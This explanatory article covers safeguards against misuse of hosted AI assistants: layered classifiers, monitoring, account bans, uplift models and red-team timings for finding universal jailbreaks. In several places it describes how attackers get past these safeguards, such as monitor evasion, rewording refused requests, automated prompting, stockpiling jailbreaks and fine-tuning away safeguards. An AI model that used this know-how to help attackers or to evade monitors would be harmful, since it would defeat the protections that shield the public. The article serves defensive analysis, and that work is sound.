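# Making AI assistants costly to misuse: attack cost, logging and how to read safeguard tests

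## What does it mean to resist misuse without stopping every attempt?

A hosted AI assistant is a language model that runs on its provider's computers. Customers reach it through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), and every request and answer passes through machines the provider controls. Misuse means using the assistant to cause harm, for instance to write malicious software or plan a weapon. A safeguard is anything the provider does to prevent, detect or respond to misuse, from training the model to refuse harmful requests to closing a customer's account.

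Safeguards sometimes fail. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a post about its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic wrote that it is "probably impossible" to make any AI model proof against every attack. The company aims to make a successful attack "very costly and high-effort to produce", and to have further defences behind the first. Resisting misuse in this sense means raising the attack cost, which is the time, money, skill and risk of exposure it takes to get harmful help past the safeguards. The hope is that most attackers will give up, or give themselves away, before they have what they need.

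### One request, step by step

Take a customer who asks an assistant to write ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand payment. Anthropic puts ransomware on the list of uses that Fable 5 should always block. If the customer asks openly, the request is a baseline violation: plainly harmful, with no attempt at disguise. (The term also covers an answer that fulfils such a request.)

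*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a full set of safeguard layers for a hypothetical developer, and the systems Anthropic and OpenAI have described publicly look much like it. The first layer is an identity check, which banks call "know your customer". The developer runs it before accepting any requests, so that a banned user will struggle to open a new account. An attacker who completes the check also gives up anonymity. However, Redwood Research, in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, thought such checks might not be possible on a provider's main API.

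An input classifier, a separate model that scores requests for harm, then checks the ransomware request. In the design of Clymer and colleagues, the classifier rejects the request at once and logs the incident against the account, so the attacker loses one attempt and has a record of it. On Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic tells the user about the block and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the attacker loses the stronger model's help.

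If the classifier misses a harmful request, the assistant may still refuse it, because its developer trained it to. If nothing else happens, the attacker loses only the time it takes to write that prompt and another. But refusals can still stop many requests. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity attack tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's result leaves about one in twelve requests for the other layers to deal with.

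If the assistant does write the code, an output classifier scores the request and the answer together before the customer sees anything. An attacker stopped at this point has already found a disguise that gets past two layers, and may now lose it. The hypothetical developer described by Clymer and colleagues adds every attack the output classifier identifies to the training data and updates both the assistant and the classifiers every 24 hours, so a method that took a week to find may stop working the next day.

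All of these measures block an answer before the user sees it. After-the-fact monitoring reviews stored records, and by then the attacker has the code and nobody can take it back. Catching the attacker at this stage still stops the rest of the project. Anthropic uses "more powerful offline classifiers" to look for attacks that the real-time ones missed. Redwood Research proposed that human experts also read the most suspicious queries, perhaps 1% of the traffic on a special service for biology questions.

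How much this resistance helps depends on how many answers the project needs. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI said it worries less about a single response that gets past one layer, based on its hypothesis that someone building a biological or chemical weapon would probably need repeated, tailored troubleshooting. Redwood Research also assumed that each weapon would take hundreds or thousands of queries. It named this assumption as a possible crux, because if between one and thirty very good answers were enough, review after the fact could easily come too late.

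The last step is action on the account. Clymer and colleagues have the developer suspend a user who repeatedly makes suspicious requests, then warn, then ban. In the worst cases, a person reviews the record and reports the user to the authorities. Redwood Research would add a lawsuit for breach of contract and would consider at least a temporary ban on the user's close associates. The identity check helps here, because a police report is far more useful when it includes the user's passport. As a milder sanction, OpenAI makes the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk, so these users lose the borderline help that other people still get.

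### What counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a customer whose request for ransomware is refused might reword it until the model writes the code. People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. A hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have drawn useful information about explosives and cybersecurity out of Fable 5. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards and deliver meaningful assistance. Elsewhere Anthropic describes jailbreaks more loosely, as "unusual ways of prompting an AI model to bypass its safeguards", without specifying how much the answer must help. Readers therefore can't tell much from a report of a jailbreak unless they know which definition it uses.

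The question had practical consequences in June 2026, when the US government placed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to get the model to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it took Fable 5 offline for everyone for more than two weeks. The company ranked the finding as minor. It said the method had reached only into the "safety margin", the probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution, and that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was judging its own product, but its complaint that the industry has no agreed scale for the severity of a jailbreak is hard to dispute.

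A universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, falls at the serious end of any such scale. Definitions differ here as well, so the number of universal jailbreaks found depends on the definition used. Anthropic counts a method as universal if it extracts detailed, accurate and comprehensive information on the majority of questions within a domain. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure, either automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into a prompt yielding the same response as unrestricted access would. A fixed method that extracts full answers to 60 out of 100 questions about malware would therefore be universal by Anthropic's definition but not by that of Clymer and colleagues.

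### How monitors err

Three rates describe how well a monitor works. Suppose customers send a million requests in a day, of which 100 are misuse. The base rate, the share of all traffic that is misuse, is 0.01%. A monitor that catches 80 of the 100 has a recall of 80%. If it also flags 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless requests, its false-positive rate is about 0.1%, and somebody has to review 1,080 flags to find the 80 cases of misuse.

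False positives affect ordinary customers. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but acknowledged that it also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. By contrast, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes updates that made Anthropic's biology classifier trigger on many fewer benign requests than it did at launch.

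A monitor can miss most harmful queries and still be useful. In an example from Redwood Research, an attacker needs 100 answers, and a monitor set to a false-positive rate of 0.1% has a 5% chance of catching each harmful query. The attacker's chance of getting all 100 queries past the monitor is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%, so the provider catches the attacker about 99.4% of the time.

That arithmetic assumes that each query has an independent chance of being caught. It doesn't apply to an attacker who has found one wording that gets past the monitor every time, and Redwood Research concedes that its scheme fails against a user who can consistently get past both the assistant and the monitors. It mainly hopes that the provider will ban people before they have made enough attempts to find such a wording. Layered safeguards in general can have the same weakness, since a second layer adds little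 if the attacks that get past the first also get past the second.

### Two principles from 1975

Raising the attacker's cost and keeping a record are both old ideas in computer security. The classic statement is *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial on protecting data on machines that many people share. They called the aim of preventing all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement". It is hard to prove that a system meets it, because the designer must show that he has anticipated every possible threat. Testers had tried to break into many general-purpose systems, and in every case they had shown that users could get at information without authority.

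Saltzer and Schroeder offered eight design principles in response, including keeping the design simple and giving each program the fewest privileges it needs. They added two more, which they credited to analysts of physical security and thought applied "only imperfectly" to computers.

The first was the work factor, which compares the cost of getting round a mechanism with the likely attacker's resources. Their example was a four-letter password, which allows 26<sup>4</sup>, or 456,976, combinations. That might be adequate against someone typing guesses at a terminal, but the same password is a minor barrier to an industrial spy whose computer tries a million passwords a second, because it can try every combination in under half a second.

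They were doubtful because few mechanisms are like passwords. Many give an attacker nothing to search through systematically, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware failure or look for a mistake in the implementation. Reliable estimates of how long that takes "are very difficult to make".

The second principle was compromise recording, which holds that where a designer cannot prevent a breach, a reliable record of it may be enough. A general who learns that the enemy has seen a battle plan can draw up another one. An unbreakable padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet works the same way, since a thief can easily get at the papers but will wreck the cabinet, and the next legitimate user will notice. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that computer systems rarely relied on this principle, because a break-in usually leaves no physical damage, and a clever attacker can undo the logical damage and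 erase any record of tampering stored inside the machine.

Smith's 2012 review, *Security Design Principles*, found that most analysts had since embraced both ideas despite this early caution. Work-factor calculations guide the choice of passwords and encryption keys, and event logging has become a standard part of secure systems. But neither principle appears in the list that Saltzer published with a new co-author in 2009.

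Only one of the two doubts, the one about work factor, still applies to AI assistants almost word for word. A jailbreak is a flaw that somebody has to find, and there is no list of combinations to count, so any estimate of the work it takes has to come from watching people try.

The doubt about recording is now somewhat weaker. A jailbreak changes what the model writes but does not by itself give the user access to the provider's stored logs, so the attacker cannot easily erase the record afterwards. The misuse may still go undiscovered, because someone has to pick its record out from millions of others. The battle plan is also an imperfect precedent, because a provider cannot recall an answer the way a general can replace a plan that the enemy has read. The provider must rely on the attacker still needing something else.

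### Who the attacker is

A work factor compares the effort an attack takes with the attacker's resources, so it depends on who is attacking. Four types of attacker cover most of the discussion. One is the curious user, who wants to see whether the assistant will say something forbidden, has no plan to act on it, and will often stop after one or two refusals.

Some attackers are novices who work alone and have a plan. Clymer and colleagues define such a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count only attempts at large-scale harm that take more than two weeks. These novices stand to gain the most from expert advice and have few ways to replace a lost account. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. Clymer and colleagues' safety case covers only these novices,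 and it depends on a separate claim that the assistant does not add to the same class of risk in any other way. A developer whose model could also help experts would have to defend that claim with other evidence.

Criminal groups already have skills and want cheaper labour from an assistant. Redwood Research reasoned that thousands or tens of thousands of people already hack for pay, so a model that is not far better than they are does its damage by lowering their costs. Safeguards against cybercrime can therefore meet a looser standard. Redwood Research guessed that a provider might only need to hold harmful queries below 100,000 to keep damage from cybercrime under $100 million, whereas a few hundred could be too many for a biological weapon. Groups can also spread their work out, and OpenAI warns of users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts and products.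 It also warns of attackers who take over the accounts of trusted customers.

A state-backed team has the most money and patience, and probably the least fear of prosecution if its own government shelters it. A ban that ends a novice's project may delay such a team by an afternoon. OpenAI's threat models for biological and chemical weapons include state programs, lone wolves and non-state groups. They also include insiders and autonomous AI agents, which don't fit neatly into any of the four types.

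### Where the provider's reach ends

Every layer described so far, apart from the model's own training, depends on the provider running the service. Fine-tuning can weaken these protections even when the provider does run it. Some providers let customers train a hosted model further on their own data, and Redwood Research pointed out that a customer might use this to teach the model information that the monitoring models lack. The provider still holds the records and can close the account. Redwood Research suggested restricting fine-tuning of powerful models to large corporate contracts.

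Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work), anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. Requests to that copy never reach the developer, so the developer can't log them or ban the user's account, and whoever runs the copy can leave out the classifiers. Refusal training remains in the weights, but an attacker can test it as often as they like with no risk of exposure. Redwood Research said that its approach does not help at all with open-source models. Clymer and colleagues left them out of scope, noting that the case for releasing them would need different arguments, such as that they make society more resilient.

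## When does raising an attacker's cost reduce harm?

Extra work for an attacker reduces harm only when it changes the outcome of the attempt, for example because the attacker gives up, gets caught, or switches to a less effective method. An attacker who would have spent a year on the project is about as dangerous if it now takes a year and a day.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued in 2024 that a provider can manage catastrophic misuse even if its models stay easy to fool. Clymer and colleagues later offered a way to calculate how much harm a given delay prevents.

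### Catching attackers with models that can be fooled

Greenblatt's premise was that ten years of research had made slow progress on getting AI models to withstand deliberate attempts to fool them, and that people could still jailbreak language models into doing almost anything. He thought a provider could accept models about as hard to fool as GPT-4 or Claude 2, as long as an attacker needed many answers and ran a risk with each request.

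For bioterrorism, Greenblatt pictured a small team without top experts that gets stuck while making its weapon, perhaps as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. The assistant would help by giving many hours of advice that human experts would refuse to give. He would therefore have the provider remove biology data, particularly on virology, from the main model's training and check that the model knows little about biology. Customers who need biology would use a separate service, with a passport check and a price perhaps five times as high. The higher price would fund close monitoring and discourage unnecessary use.

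A provider can't do the same for cybercrime, because the main model will probably be capable of it whatever the provider does. Monitoring then has to be cheap enough to cover all traffic. Greenblatt suggested using weak models to screen every input, running more expensive checks on a random sample and on anything suspicious, and having people read perhaps the worst 0.01%.

The cybercrime plan is much less strict than the biology plan, because a single success with a biological weapon may be catastrophic. Cybercrime does its damage through cheap labour and many requests, so the provider can estimate the total damage so far and add stricter measures, such as identity checks, if it approaches a limit.

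Greenblatt also raised the objection that his arithmetic covers only one attacker. In the example given earlier, an attacker who needs 100 answers has a 0.6% chance of getting them all past the monitor. If 200 people try, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 70%. He proposed that once more than three FBI investigations into suspected weapon projects on the service are open, the provider must shut the service down or make its monitoring much more reliable. If attackers came one at a time, the chance that one would succeed before the fourth investigation would be only about 2%. It could be far higher if they all started in the same month, because the investigations might open too late to stop the others.

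### Do the monitors have to be robust?

The plan still relies on automated monitors, and people can fool those too. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and a human reader needs 15 seconds for each. Reading them all would take about 520 people working eight-hour days. If a monitor picks out the most suspicious 0.1%, one person can read those in a little over four hours. Almost all of that saving comes from trusting the monitor's ranking, so if an attacker can reliably get a low score, no human will read their requests.

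Redwood Research accepts that more robust models would help considerably. But monitoring is easier than refusing, because the assistant has to refuse every time and a monitor only has to catch the attacker once. The provider can also run several monitors that differ in their training and in how much of the conversation they see, and choose among them at random. An attacker then can't be sure which monitor will read a request, and may lose their account while trying to find out.

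This argument is weaker if the attacker can practise elsewhere. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that malicious actors may be able to use downloadable models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, where control and monitoring make the search harder. Greenblatt had proposed a test that allows for this by letting a red team, people the developer asks to attack its safeguards, practise on open models and rival services first. The plan passes if a team of biology and language-model experts still can't complete about 50 varied requests without a very high chance of being caught. (A monitor that catches 5% of requests would catch such a team about 92% of the time over 50 requests, if its misses were independent.) Greenblatt hoped somebody would test experimentally whether the plan works.

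### From hours of evasion to expected harm

Uplift is how much more harm people can do with the assistant than with the other means at hand. Clymer and colleagues calculate it from the following quantities:

- *a*, the expected number of attempts per year, and *D*, the expected damage from each success
- *T*, the time an attacker is willing to invest, which varies from person to person with probability density *f*(*t*)
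- *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*), the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t* with no assistant, and *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*t*), the same chance with an assistant that has no safeguards
- *Q*, the number of harmful requests an attacker makes per week when nothing stands in the way
- *E*(*r*), the total time it takes to get *r* requests past the safeguards

The red team supplies *E*(*r*). Experts on the threat estimate the rest, using tests of the assistant's capabilities for *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *Q*.

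The developer starts with the risk in a world without the assistant:

*R*<sub>none</sub> = *aD* ∫ *p*<sub>none</sub>(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

This is the number of attempts, times the damage from a success, times the success rate averaged over how long people persist. The published equation has *p*<sub>pre</sub> in place of *p*<sub>none</sub>. That must be a misprint, because *p*<sub>pre</sub> includes the assistant's help and this quantity describes a world without the assistant.

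The next step adds the safeguards:

*p*<sub>post</sub>(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *p*<sub>pre</sub>(*r*/*Q*)

In this model, safeguards only slow attackers down. An attacker who makes 10 requests a week to an unguarded assistant has 80 answers after 8 weeks. If safeguards add 20 weeks, the attacker has the same 80 answers, and the same chance of success, after 28 weeks.

The developer then calculates *R*<sub>post</sub> in the same way as *R*<sub>none</sub>, with *p*<sub>post</sub> as the success curve. The uplift is *R*<sub>post</sub> − *R*<sub>none</sub>.

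### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 100 people a year attempt some harmful project. The time each is willing to spend on it follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 10 weeks, so the share willing to work for at least *w* weeks is e<sup>−*w*/10</sup>. The project always succeeds after exactly 40 weeks of unaided work or exactly 8 weeks with the assistant.

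| Situation | Weeks needed | Successes per 100 attempts | Share of uplift removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 40 | 1.8 | – |
| Assistant, no safeguards | 8 | 44.9 | 0% |
| 10 hours of evasion | 8.25 | 43.8 | 2.6% |
| 1 week of evasion | 9 | 40.7 | 9.9% |
| 10 weeks of evasion | 18 | 16.5 | 65.9% |
| 20 weeks of evasion | 28 | 6.1 | 90.1% |

One week of evasion removes about 10% of the uplift, and 20 weeks remove about 90%. At 32 weeks of evasion, the assistant no longer saves any time, so a sensible attacker would do without it. These percentages depend on how long attackers are willing to spend, but not on the damage *D*. If attackers were willing to spend 50 weeks on average, one week of evasion would remove only about 4% of the uplift, and 20 weeks about 70%.

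The effect also depends on whether the attacker has to spend the time once or for every request. Spending ten hours on a universal jailbreak that then works for all 80 requests barely changes the result. If each request takes ten hours, the total is 800 hours, or 20 forty-hour weeks, which removes nine-tenths of the uplift. Any figure for hours of evasion should therefore come with the number of harmful answers those hours produced.

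Real values for these curves are scarce. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices problems from eight sets of biosecurity-relevant tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who had language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). That suggests a real gap between *p*<sub>pre</sub> and *p*<sub>none</sub>, but accuracy on computer-based problems can't be converted into weeks of work on a weapon. Most participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting the dual-use information they needed despite the safeguards, so their evasion time, *E*(*r*), was probably close to zero, though safeguards may be stricter about more plainly dangerous requests.

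### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They concede that some are false, without saying which, but argue that a developer can make all six conservative by choosing cautious values.

1. Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt. This is reasonable for a project with slow physical steps and doubtful for much of cybercrime.
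2. A fixed number of attempts occur each year, spread evenly. This is doubtful, because a famous attack or a well-publicized new model could set off a cluster of them.
3. Attempts are independent of each other. This is false as soon as attackers share methods.
4. The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes. This is doubtful as well, since an assistant might also make a successful attack more damaging or encourage people who would never have tried.
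5. Attackers make the same requests as they would to an unguarded assistant, in the same order, and just take longer. Real attackers adapt. Common Dreams, a US news site, quotes a report in which Anthropic says that sophisticated actors know providers are trying to detect dangerous uses. The news site adds that such people use the appearance of legitimate science to evade the safeguards.
6. Attackers want a fixed number of answers per day and gain little from more. A developer can handle this by setting the number high.

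Letting the red team take the requests in any order, starting with the easiest, partly addresses the fifth assumption. It gives the red team an advantage over real attackers, who usually need particular answers at particular stages. There is no similar fix for the independence assumption. A separate simulation covers shared jailbreaks.

### From an estimate to a safety case

A developer still has to decide whether the estimated risk is low enough to release the assistant. The UK AI Security Institute took part in the work, and its summary, *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, presents the link between test results and such decisions as the paper's main contribution.

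The safety case starts with a threshold for expected harm. The developer then has to defend three claims: that the assistant adds significant risk only by helping novices along the one route to harm under study, that the risk from this route stays below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the assistant is available.

Three policies support the claim about the threshold. The developer tests the safeguards before release and doesn't release an assistant whose estimated risk is too high. A red team continues testing after release and may search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as a real attacker could. If the estimated risk approaches the threshold, the developer has one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access, a deadline that Clymer and colleagues call arbitrary.

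Much of the evidence depends on expert judgement. Experts decide whether the test requests resemble what attackers would ask, whether the parameters are cautious enough, and whether the six assumptions are conservative. The paper describes its uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters. It also warns that combining cautious assumptions could lead to "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily. The model is more useful for finding which guesses most affect the result than for producing a precise estimate.

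### A jailbreak found once and shared

A red team may need weeks to find a universal jailbreak, but someone who reads about it online can use it within minutes. Once the jailbreak is public, *E*(*r*) falls almost to zero for everyone. In the invented example, successes would rise from 6 to nearly 45 per 100 attempts.

Clymer and colleagues simulated attackers who begin at random times and whose safeguards all stop working on a chosen day. An attacker who is halfway through a project keeps their progress and continues at the speed of someone using the assistant without safeguards. With the example parameters, the annualized risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a developer who reacts within one month would have time to spare.

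The three-month figure illustrates the method and can't be applied to any real assistant. The delay exists because attackers need time to finish what they have started, so if a project takes only two weeks with the assistant's help, one month could be too long. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try, but a widely reported jailbreak might well attract more of them.

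The developer in the safety case pays a bounty for reported jailbreaks, and buys them on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might conceivably spend. It uses any it obtains in the daily update of the assistant and its classifiers. Anthropic is taking similar steps. It has opened a programme for outside researchers to report possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5, and is creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It is also drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, which would give a jailbreak a higher score if it is already widely known and easy to find online. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report has a separate section on publicly known universal jailbreaks.

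Posting an attack method publicly also helps the defender, because the provider can read the post. A small group that keeps a working method to itself may be harder to deal with than thousands of people who post it, because the provider has to notice the method in its own records or hope that a red team finds it independently.

### Switching to another model

An attacker who finds one assistant too much trouble can try another. The uplift model accounts for this only if *p*<sub>none</sub> includes all the other assistants an attacker could use. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) defines misuse uplift as the advantage an attacker gets from a strong, guarded model over a weak model that answers harmful questions freely. If the weak model can already do the task, the uplift is zero, however easy the strong model's safeguards are to bypass.

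Suppose, in the invented example, that a downloadable model cuts the unaided time from 40 weeks to 12. About 30 in 100 attempts now succeed without the hosted assistant, and 45 still succeed with it if it has no safeguards. The provider's safeguards can therefore prevent at most about 15 successes per 100 attempts. Safeguards that take four weeks to evade are enough to achieve this, because an attacker facing a longer delay would switch to the downloadable model. Increasing the evasion time to 20 weeks would prevent no more successes, although it reduced them to 6 in 100 before the downloadable model appeared.

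A provider can then report truthfully that its assistant adds very little risk while the total risk is high. Anthropic defended Fable 5 after the Amazon report by comparing it with other models. Weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, including Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese competitor Moonshot AI, and every model Anthropic tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic's severity scale also gives a low score to a jailbreak that unlocks only what existing tools can do. This is a fair way to judge a single jailbreak, but if every provider defends its model by comparing it with the others, nobody is responsible for the total risk.

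Downloadable models are the hardest case, because their users can leave the safeguards out. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to do this themselves, and it identifies highly motivated malicious actors as the main concern.

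Even a safeguard that users can remove might stop some casual misuse. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), an economic model of open releases, treats such a safeguard as worth including when the opportunistic misuse it deters, plus any reduction in irreversible harm, outweighs the friction it causes for people doing defensive work and any other benefits lost by including it. Either side can be larger, so a default safeguard on a downloadable model is not automatically a good idea.

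Hosted safeguards do the most good while the guarded model is clearly better than anything an attacker can get elsewhere. Attackers may have preferred less guarded models, but the evidence is weak. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. None involved Fable or the related Mythos models, apart from one case of illicit distillation (training another model on their answers). However, Fable 5 came out only in June 2026 and was then offline for more than two weeks, and the report describes selected cases that Anthropic detected.

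If good substitutes are freely available, society has to reduce the damage by other means. Clymer and colleagues mention hardening critical infrastructure and using AI to find and fix software flaws quickly. In their equations, these measures lower *D* or the chance of success, and they work regardless of which model, if any, an attacker uses.

### Harm that needs few requests or little time

In Redwood Research's calculation, the share of attackers stopped depends on how many answers they need. The monitor that catches 5% of requests stops 99.4% of attackers who need 100 answers, but only about 79% of those who need 30 and 40% of those who need 10. An attacker who needs one answer gets it 95% of the time. To stop 99.4% of attackers who need 10 answers, the monitor would have to catch about 40% of requests.

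As assistants improve, a project may take fewer requests. An assistant that outperforms human experts might solve in one reply a problem that would take a weaker model a week of conversation. With each new model, a provider therefore has to estimate again how many requests a project needs.

The safety case allows a month to respond, which is too long if someone with a universal jailbreak can cause large-scale harm in a few days. Clymer and colleagues leave these fast threats as an open question. They also say their method is hard to apply where someone can do significant harm with a few requests, or where there are too many routes to harm for any set of test requests to represent.

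In such cases the provider has to rely on stopping the answer before anyone reads it. Redwood Research suggests blocking far more requests than people could review, for example the most suspicious 2% when reviewers can read only 0.2%, or passing them to a model too weak to help. It also suggests removing dangerous knowledge from the main model, which leaves less for a monitor to catch. Both measures deny some help to legitimate users, most of all biologists and security researchers.

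### When ten hours is trivial

The UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. Even ten hours of evasion work is a small part of any project that takes months, and in the invented example it removes less than 3% of the uplift. A state-backed team could assign the work to one employee and have it done by the next day.

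The provider's best response is to make the attacker keep finding new jailbreaks. If patching forced the attacker in the example to find a new one on each of the project's 40 working days, at ten hours each, the searches would take 400 hours, or ten weeks, and remove about two-thirds of the uplift. This assumes that the provider notices the method every day and that each new jailbreak is as hard to find as the last. Neither is certain, and a patch might block one wording but leave a close variant working.

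Searching for a jailbreak also exposes the attacker to detection. Ten hours of work could leave hundreds of failed requests on record, many of them suspicious. Clymer and colleagues therefore add time to a red-team member's score for each account that the safeguards would have banned. A skilled criminal with stolen accounts will lose less from detection than a novice who has used a real passport.

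For people who attack for profit, cost may work more like a switch. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) analyses a game in which a defender invests first and an attacker then decides how much effort to make. Once the attacker's cost parameter reaches 4, in a range from 0.125 to 8, the basic defences deter the attack and the defender has no reason to buy more. Faster repair also makes the attacker invest less, because a successful break-in is worth less if it doesn't last. In one comparison, a defender who could pay for faster repair as well as faster discovery cut the expected time under compromise from 0.79 to 0.30 units, and its own total cost from 6.57 to 4.10. These are abstract units, so they can't show whether ten hours is above or below the threshold for any real criminal. The *AI Security Leaderboard* puts attack costs in dollars, which at least allows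 a comparison with what a crime might earn. (*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak.)

Comparing an attacker's effort with the likely profit doesn't help much against a government or a committed terrorist, who may not be trying to make money. Ten hours of work won't deter them, so the defence has to depend on detection or on keeping the most dangerous capabilities away from ordinary accounts.

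### Jailbreaks held in reserve

*Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests that attackers may be saving their best jailbreaks for stronger models, whereas everything so far assumes that they use the good ones they find. Using a jailbreak makes it easier for the provider to discover and patch it. The same jailbreak may also be more useful next year, if it still works, because the assistant will be able to do more. If some attackers reason like this, today's attacks make safeguards look stronger than they are.

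The post works through the choice with a toy model. Let *h* be the jailbreak's half-life in months, the time after which there is an even chance that it has stopped working. Let *τ* be the time in which AI capability doubles. The value of a working jailbreak grows by one unit per doubling, so the expected value of waiting Δ months is

*U*(Δ) = 2<sup>−Δ/*h*</sup> (1 + Δ/*τ*)

and the best delay is *h*/ln 2 − *τ*, or zero if that is negative. The post takes *τ* as roughly 4.3 months, from measurements by METR, a research organization that tracks how long a task AI systems can complete. With a half-life of one year, the attacker should wait about 13 months and can expect nearly twice the value of using the jailbreak at once. With a half-life under three months, there is no reason to wait.

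Nobody knows the half-life of a good jailbreak. The post cites an estimate of about five years for secret flaws in ordinary software, but a jailbreak has to keep working on new models and against new classifiers, and many probably don't. The post also assumes that attackers plan ahead and that providers keep improving their safeguards. Its author thinks it reasonably likely that some very well-funded groups are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence. Such evidence would be hard to get, because once an attacker has finished testing a jailbreak, it adds nothing to the provider's records until it is used.

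The post also mentions a simpler explanation for the lack of strong attacks. Many capable people may not have started looking for jailbreaks, because current models are still too weak to be useful to them. In that case too, past attacks would be a poor guide to attacks on a much stronger model. A provider can address both possibilities before any attack occurs by paying skilled outsiders to look for the same jailbreaks and by testing old ones against each new model. Fixing the jailbreaks they find shortens the time that any copies saved by others are likely to keep working.

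## How is the cost of getting past safeguards measured?

The uplift model requires an estimate of how long safeguards delay an attacker, and the best way to get one is to have people attack real systems. Testers report the results in three ways. Some count the hours an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak. Others estimate the money an attacker would spend on requests while looking for one. Still others use a severity scale to grade a known jailbreak by how much it helps an attacker and how easily other people could use it.

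### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two leading models released six months apart. The institute's red team searched each model for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests. This took 10 minutes on the older model and more than seven hours on the newer one. The two jailbreaks had similar success rates, 98% and 89%. The institute also reports that the forbidden information its jailbreaks extract is almost as accurate as the answers of a similar model without safeguards.

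The 40-fold increase is real progress, but the two times measure different kinds of work. The tester found and applied a public attack on the older model but needed a new attack for the newer one.

How long an attack takes also depends on what the attacker wants and which model they choose. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on his work leading the institute's red team, Davies (2025) said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among the latest models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and others about five hours. In the Trends Report, one downloadable model took 20 minutes, compared with five hours for a well-defended hosted model.

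Davies attributed the improvement to companies' investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's score on a standard capability test explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted attacks. A provider therefore can't assume its next model will be harder to jailbreak just because it is more capable.

Later results don't continue the upward trend, but they aren't directly comparable because they concern cybersecurity rather than biology. The institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including tasks in which the model acts over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify how well the final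 version worked. Penligent, a security vendor, reports that the institute also found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch of GPT-5.6, some of them within hours.

These times are all for specialists. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than seven hours to develop a similar attack, but doesn't estimate how much longer. The times also exclude the work of building tools beforehand. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a request. Someone without that algorithm would have to write it or type a great many prompts.

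The testers also improve. Davies said his team came up with more sophisticated attacks each time defenders made progress. Safeguards that took seven hours to get past in 2025 might take the same team two hours a year later, even if they hadn't changed. He called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the institute was working on better ones.

A single timed success is also weak evidence about the average time needed to find a jailbreak. If the chance of finding one is the same in every hour of work, one success after six hours is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true average anywhere from under two hours to more than 200. Several teams working separately on the same version of a model would narrow that range, provided they were all told to look for the same thing.

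### Thousands of hours with no universal jailbreak

The best-known figure for red-team hours comes from Anthropic's early tests of input and output classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype. None found a universal jailbreak, which in this study meant one that, on most of the target questions, drew out about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. The prototype achieved this partly by refusing far too many harmless requests.

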